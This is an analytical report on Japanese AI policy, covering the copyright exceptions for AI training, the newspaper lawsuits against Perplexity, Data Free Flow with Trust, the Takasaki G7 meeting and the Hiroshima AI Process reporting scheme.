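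By October the government was planning to require companies that hold large data sets to notify it before passing sensitive personal data to anyone else, according to a Kyodo report on the Thai site RYT9 (2026). The aim was to protect national security, particularly against hostile actors abroad who might use AI to exploit the data. Notifying the government would not necessarily help the patient either.

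### Copyright

No substantive statement by Kono on copyright has turned up in his published interviews or in the council's minutes. His remarks of 30 April mention intellectual property once, as something to protect when governments demand access to data. The G7 ministers jointly listed copyright as a subject for later talks. At the council in May, the deputy education minister, Kazuo Yana, spoke for the government on copyright. He promised to explain the existing law to worried creators while experts worked through the open questions.

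Japan's copyright law is unusually generous to AI developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone copy a work without permission or payment if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, and it applies to commercial companies too. The reasoning is that copyright rewards authors when people read or view their work, and that a computer extracting patterns from a novel isn't reading it in that sense.

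The permission does not cover copying if the copier also wants the expression itself. A proviso excludes copying that would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests, given the kind of work and how the copier uses it.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs took comments on its draft guidance on generative AI and copyright, replied to the main ones in *「AIと著作権に関する考え方について」（素案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見*, and published the final version in March 2024. Under the guidance, if an illustrator has posted 200 drawings of a character online, a company needs no licence to include them among the billions of pictures it uses to train a general image model. Someone who trains the model further on those 200 drawings so that it will reproduce the character does need one. Pictures that share only the illustrator's style do not infringe her copyright, even if she loses commissions to them, because copyright does not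 protect style.

The agency read the proviso narrowly. Its standard example is a database sold for data analysis, because a developer who copies it without paying deprives the owner of a sale. The proviso may also cover a website that blocks automated copying, if there are signs that its owner plans to sell such a database. On this reading, a newspaper with a digital archive has a reasonable argument, but the illustrator has almost none. The guidance does not bind the courts, which could read the article differently.

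At the May 2023 meeting, one council member thought the law was broadly right but was open to discussing a separate scheme for paying rights holders. Another feared that Japanese developers would hold back out of consideration for creators while foreign companies trained on Japanese works and got to market first.

In April 2024 the telecoms company NTT, which builds its own language model, and the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper called for legislation. Their *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* recommends hard law "without hesitation" for elections and security, and an update to copyright law so that owners can enforce their rights in practice without excessive limits on AI. It accepts that this will take time and proposes soft law and industry rules until then. The 2026 election rules go some of the way, but they carry no penalties and so fall short of the enforceable restrictions the companies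 had in mind. The proposal is vaguer on copyright and does not include new wording for Article 30-4. The two companies might have struggled to agree on any, since publishers want payment and developers want data.

In August 2025 the Yomiuri sued Perplexity, an American company whose service answers questions by searching the web and summarising the results. It demanded about 2.2 billion yen for the alleged copying of nearly 120,000 articles. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued Perplexity later that month. They also complained that it had cited their articles alongside wrong answers, so their case is partly about misinformation.

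These suits are a poor test of whether AI companies may train on newspapers for free. Perplexity fetches articles to tell users what is in them, and the culture agency had already advised that Article 30-4 does not cover such copying if the service is meant to reproduce the articles' expression. The outcome may depend largely on how closely the summaries follow the originals, because copyright does not protect facts.

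Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI released that autumn, raised a problem closer to the illustrator's. Users quickly made clips of famous anime characters. In October CODA, a trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. OpenAI had let copyright owners opt out, but CODA replied that Japanese law generally requires prior permission. CODA's argument is strong for clips that reproduce a character, but hard to reconcile with Article 30-4 when applied to all training.

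The government's panel on intellectual property and AI, AI時代の知的財産権検討会, met that month for the first time since its interim report. Payment remained an open question. Satoshi Narihara (2025), a law scholar at Kyushu University, points out in *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* that AI services may compete with the news media whose articles they are trained on, and treats returning some of the profit to those media as an unsolved legal problem. A court can stop an infringement, but only parliament could require payment for copying that Article 30-4 allows.

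### Where guidance runs out

Guidance is most likely to work when the fault also hurts the company receiving it. A developer whose model gets the name of Japan's prime minister wrong will lose Japanese customers, so it has its own reasons to follow advice on data quality, and public data sets would make that cheaper. Courts need not be involved unless the error harms someone.

A platform is in a different position because it earns money from a scam advertisement until someone makes it stop running it. Suzuki's case for making the platform liable is persuasive, since a victim's right to sue the fraudster is worth little if nobody can find him. For medical records, guidance can set out what a hospital should publish, but the patient also needs a regulator willing to give orders and a way to sue jointly with others. Courts already enforce copyright, but the illustrator, unlike the Yomiuri, probably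 can't afford to sue.

None of this would do much about the most extreme risks. Kono's interviews, his G7 remarks and the council's minutes contain no known statement by him about people losing control of AI or AI causing a catastrophe. NTT and the Yomiuri warned that unchecked generative AI could in the worst case bring down democracy and lead to wars, though they had in mind a collapse of trust between people. If a system escaped its developers' control, a right to compensation afterwards would help little. The law would have to impose duties before release, as the LDP's volunteer drafters proposed for frontier developers in 2024.

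## Aligning rules across the G7

Kono pursued international coordination through data policy. In April 2023 he wanted a permanent body to help data move across borders, and he treated generative AI as a reason to set it up sooner. Other ministers led the G7's separate effort on AI rules. Both projects were based on the assumption that countries could keep quite different laws and still make them work together.

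### Data Free Flow with Trust

At Davos in January 2019, Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, proposed Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), a plan for moving data across borders with safeguards. The G20 endorsed it in Osaka later that year. By backing the plan, governments accepted that they govern data in different ways, according to the G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership* (2023). Within the G7, for example, Europe's strong privacy safeguards differed from the American approach, Stephanie Borg Psaila wrote in Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #109* (2023).

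At the end of the Takasaki meeting, Kono listed four areas of work: data localisation, government access to data, regulatory cooperation and what he called data collaboration. A Japanese carmaker, for example, might want to train driving software on video from its cars in Germany, India and the United States. Data localisation laws may require it to keep the video in the country where it was filmed. If the video does leave, the company may worry that a foreign government will demand it, so Kono wanted more trustworthy rules on government access. Regulatory cooperation would deal with differences between privacy laws, such as over whether a blurred face is still personal data. Data collaboration covers sharing between companies as well as countries, as when several carmakers pool their recordings of accidents.

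Japan made two practical proposals: an international database of data regulations and a regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial, for new privacy technology. The carmaker could use the database to look up each country's requirements, but the database would not change them.

To run all this, Kono wanted an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP) set up within a year. He described it as the world's first international organisation on data to combine governments and the private sector, with a permanent secretariat. In *Data Free Flow With Trust*, a paper for the American think tank the McCain Institute, Kono (2025) argued that a forum of governments was not enough because most technical expertise is in companies and universities. In the web version, he also doubted that countries could bargain over data reciprocally, as they do over trade. A country can restore a tariff if its partner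 cheats, but it can't take back a file that someone has already copied.

Kono thought better generative AI made DFFT more urgent because it increased both the damage that mishandled or false data could do and the potential benefits of well-managed data. He did not explain the link to borders, but Global Solutions Initiative (2026) explains that AI depends on vast data sets spanning many countries, and that governments have responded with new laws on how companies collect, store and share data. The carmaker therefore has more to gain from moving its video than before, but it also has more rules to comply with.

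This is a good argument for clearer rules on data transfers. It is much less relevant to AI regulation, because it concerns what goes into a model rather than how people use it.

The IAP arrived roughly on time. On 1 December 2023 G7 ministers reaffirmed their support for it as a way to fill gaps in international governance (G7, 2023), and by March 2024 it existed under the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But it is more modest than Kono's description suggests. The OECD houses the secretariat, an existing committee of governments makes policy, and working groups of officials and experts advise the committee, according to *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* from Japan's Digital Agency. The OECD's DFFT Expert Community, which was taking members by April 2024, supports that committee and a working party on privacy, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *OECD Expert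 Community*.

Kono accepted that governments would still have to turn the experts' conclusions into rules, which they have been slow to do. ITIF's *How G7 Can Use Data Free Flow With Trust* (July 2023) called on the G7 to turn DFFT from a talking point into an action plan, and predicted that divisions among like-minded countries would make this difficult. In June 2026, a Japanese vice-minister was still speaking at the OECD about moving DFFT "from concept to implementation", according to Japan's Digital Agency's *Vice-Minister Misumi attended the OECD Ministerial Meeting 2026* (2026). Kono got his secretariat, but there is little sign so far that it has removed barriers for companies like the carmaker.

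### The Takasaki meeting

Kono co-chaired the G7 digital and tech ministers' meeting in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023 with Matsumoto, the communications minister, and Nishimura, the industry minister. India, Indonesia and Ukraine sent guests. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023), from Japan's Digital Agency, summarises Kono's seven bilateral meetings. The summaries mention data flows in all seven and AI in four.

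The ministers agreed that AI regulation should be "risk-based" and "preserve an open and enabling environment" for developing the technology, according to Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). They also recognised that "policy instruments" for achieving trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". This allowed the EU to finish its AI Act and Japan to keep its guidelines, and each could fairly call its approach risk-based.

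Nishimura had wanted more, telling reporters beforehand that Japan hoped for agreement on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". The G7 (2023) ministers endorsed agile governance in their declaration's passage on emerging technologies in general, but the passage on AI contains no objection to a comprehensive law.

Drafts that the Yomiuri Shimbun obtained show that the G7 digital ministers considered closer alignment on AI rules than they finally agreed to. Nine days before the meeting, the newspaper reported that the G7 would aim for coherent governance with shared evaluation criteria, in a story republished as Asia News Network's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023). Its account after the meeting, carried by Asia News Network (2023), describes a mid-April draft in which the members would aim at consistent AI rules. Negotiators had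 also considered a call to assess AI models under common standards. The ministers dropped both passages. European negotiators strongly resisted the passage on consistent rules, and the EU tried to make intergovernmental talks on AI rules a "long-term goal". At Japan's initiative, the ministers settled on "interoperability".

Japan wanted consistent rules across the G7 although it had no AI statute, while the EU, which was writing one, did not want them. Consistent rules would have needed the consent of Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, and would probably have been weaker than the AI Act. The Yomiuri's sources believed that the Europeans feared this. A G7 promise of consistency would also have given the Act's opponents an argument just three days after EU lawmakers reached a preliminary agreement on a new draft on 27 April.

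Japan wanted the passage to offset the moves by some members to quickly tighten their rules on ChatGPT, because it thought excessive regulation might slow the technology. It presumably also suited Japanese exporters for their government to influence rules they would have to obey in Europe. Once consistency was no longer an option, interoperability was a sensible second choice for Japan because it kept the talks going without committing the country to a statute.

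The Yomiuri relied on unnamed sources, and no European official confirmed the motive on the record. In public, Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president, presented the outcome as proof that the EU was "definitely not alone". No known account credits Kono with the compromise. Matsumoto was responsible for the G7 talks on AI governance, and Kono's closing remarks presented AI mainly as a reason for DFFT.

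### What interoperability means

Interoperability between laws means that national rules work together without being identical. The ministers planned to pursue it through international technical standards and OECD work comparing countries' frameworks for trustworthy AI.

Alignment could mean several things for the Tokyo company that sells hiring software in Paris and Osaka. At a minimum, someone would publish a table showing which Japanese guidelines match which European duties. It would help more if Japan and Europe accepted the same bias test, so that the company could run it once. The company would benefit most from mutual recognition, under which European authorities would accept a Japanese certificate as proof of compliance, but the ministers did not promise this.

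The term "interoperable" is loose enough that specialists can misread it. Borg Psaila took the commitment to interoperable tools to mean that AI tools should work together seamlessly, but the declaration is about tools for governing AI, such as standards and methods of checking systems. She was more justified in calling the ministers' plan for talks on generative AI "vague, non-committal".

### The Hiroshima AI Process

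The plan soon became more specific. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to start the Hiroshima AI Process and discuss generative AI by the end of the year, according to *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. On 30 October, the leaders issued 11 guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI and a code of conduct with 11 matching actions.

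Under the code, developers should look for risks before releasing a model and for vulnerabilities afterwards. They should also report publicly on the system, keep it secure and help people recognise AI-generated content. The code also covers safety research, technical standards and safeguards on input data. In December the ministers adopted a version of the principles for everyone involved with AI, including users, which is why some accounts, such as *The Gender Code* (2025), count twelve principles. Both the code and the principles are voluntary. The G7 took about five months to agree the code, and could hardly have agreed a treaty with penalties in that time.

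Kono had a small part in what followed. In March 2024 he attended one day of the G7 ministers' meeting in Italy. The ministers agreed to develop ways of monitoring how companies apply the code, and planned a toolkit for AI in the public sector, which was closer to his own job. Japan's Digital Agency's *Results of G7 Industry, Technology and Digital Ministerial Meeting* (2024) records that he discussed the follow-up to Hiroshima with an Italian minister and AI governance with Vestager. DFFT was on the agenda of all five of his formal bilateral meetings. By 15 October, when the ministers reviewed the OECD's trial of a reporting scheme, he had been out of office for two weeks.

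Kishida led the effort to recruit other countries. Kyodo News' *Japan eyes launch of new dialogue framework on int'l AI regulations* (2024) reported his plan for a group of "Friends" of the process, and Japan launched the group that May. By March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions, and a parallel partners' group had 38 companies and other organisations, according to CAIDP's timeline *Hiroshima AI Process*. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is an advocacy group that belongs to the partners' group. The membership is better evidence of goodwill than of coordination, because governments can join without changing any law.

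### The company reports

The OECD opened the reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies answer questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports (25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026) from about 44 organisations, 16 of which filed in both years.

The 16 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea, but not Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. When the OECD launched a simpler version of the scheme in May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). Only about 20 of them had filed by the end of November. Mistral, the leading French developer, had not. The remaining organisations have until 15 January 2027 to file if they want to be included in the OECD's next analysis.

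*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered one model and others the whole company, which made them difficult to compare. Most did not clearly separate a company's current practices from its plans. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates.

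The questions were partly to blame, because many covered whether a company did something but not how. Companies also had different readers in mind. *The HAIP reporting framework*, from the OECD, identified five audiences through interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report could help a company's staff find gaps and settle who was responsible for what. Customers and regulators cannot see that benefit from outside the company.

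The 2026 version combines tick-boxes with written answers and distinguishes developers from companies that only use AI. *Inside AI risk management*, by OECD staff, argues that this makes practices easier to compare. It probably does, though ticked boxes are no easier to verify than written answers.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the scheme as a first attempt at standard reporting on AI risk and note that it is still voluntary and unverified. They also examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies disclose in their own documents. Companies seem to discuss the familiar risks when they can choose what to disclose. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

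They compare AI reporting with climate reporting, which began as voluntary and inconsistent and later became compulsory in many places. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison supports a legal duty to report on AI, but the effect may not be as large, because investors have no agreed unit, like tonnes of carbon, for comparing how safely companies develop AI.

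### Coordination without common law

Businesses want interoperability because it saves them work. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that conflicting definitions of risk and transparency make compliance harder. The complaint is reasonable, though Salesforce has an interest in the matter because it sells in many countries and helped with the new version of the scheme.

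There is some evidence of overlap. In June 2026 the French safety centre CeSIA compared the Hiroshima reporting questions with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions touched on matters that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, showed strong or partial alignment. A company could therefore reuse much of its European paperwork for a Hiroshima report, though that report is voluntary.

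The savings are smaller in the other direction. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, so the hiring-software company could file an excellent report and still have to meet every requirement of the EU's Act.

Habuka argues for national choice in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. He thinks neither Europe's special duties for software that evaluates people nor Japan's reliance on existing laws is inherently better. European authorities can act when a company skips a required procedure, while enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has resulted. He argues that countries with different systems can still share principles and standards, and he counts the Hiroshima process as a success of this approach. The Takasaki drafts give him some support, because seven friendly governments and the EU could not even agree to aim for consistent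 rules.

But when only one country enforces a shared checklist, people elsewhere may not benefit from it. The hiring company saves money if Paris and Osaka use the same test for bias, but the applicant in Osaka is better off only if the company runs the test, and nobody there can make it do so. CAIDP told the G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and asked for enforceable policies. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that speakers at the Paris AI summit that February were also disappointed with voluntary pledges, although the Hiroshima scheme was at least standardising the questions.

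Governments also agree most easily where the wording is most general. A government can support "risk identification" without deciding which risks are unacceptable or who bears the cost of avoiding them. *The Gender Code* notes that neither the principles nor the code of conduct mentions gender, though readers can extend the duties on risk to cover it. Readers can do the same for many other harms, and two countries may extend the duties differently.

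The choice Japan has preserved may matter little to exporters. Once the hiring company has built its logs, bias checks and human override for Paris, maintaining a looser version for Osaka may cost more than selling the same one in both places. The company would then follow the EU's rules by default, without any G7 agreement. Applicants in Osaka might benefit, but Japan would have had no vote on the rules' design. A Japanese vendor that sells only at home doesn't face this pressure. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, which has delayed the effect, and nobody can yet tell how strong it will be.

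The evidence shows that countries with different kinds of law have agreed on vocabulary and on questions for companies, which is less than Japan's supporters tend to claim. The process has not brought the countries' laws closer together. Since the G7 published the code, the EU has adopted a binding Act and Japan a statute without penalties, while the United States, as Habuka describes it, has made technological dominance its aim. Habuka suggests that Japan could give the reports more weight by drawing on them when it investigates advanced models under the AI Promotion Act.

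The G7 has continued the process under each presidency, though its emphasis has changed. At Kananaskis in June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders launched a plan to speed up AI adoption, with the Hiroshima work as the plan's section on trust. That December, their ministers noted an interest in the reporting scheme's "continued uptake". France hosted the launch of the new version in May 2026. None of these meetings made the code compulsory.

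By the autumn, the discussion had moved towards security. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji, 2026) reports that Takaichi, now prime minister, joined a French-hosted meeting online on 9 November 2026 and called for cooperation against AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. She also wants Japan to host an AI summit soon. Different national rules are harder to justify for these dangers than for hiring software, because a model released under the loosest rules can cause damage in the country with the strictest. Governments would need at least a shared way to test such models before release. Negotiators at Takasaki dropped a call for common standards that might have been a start.
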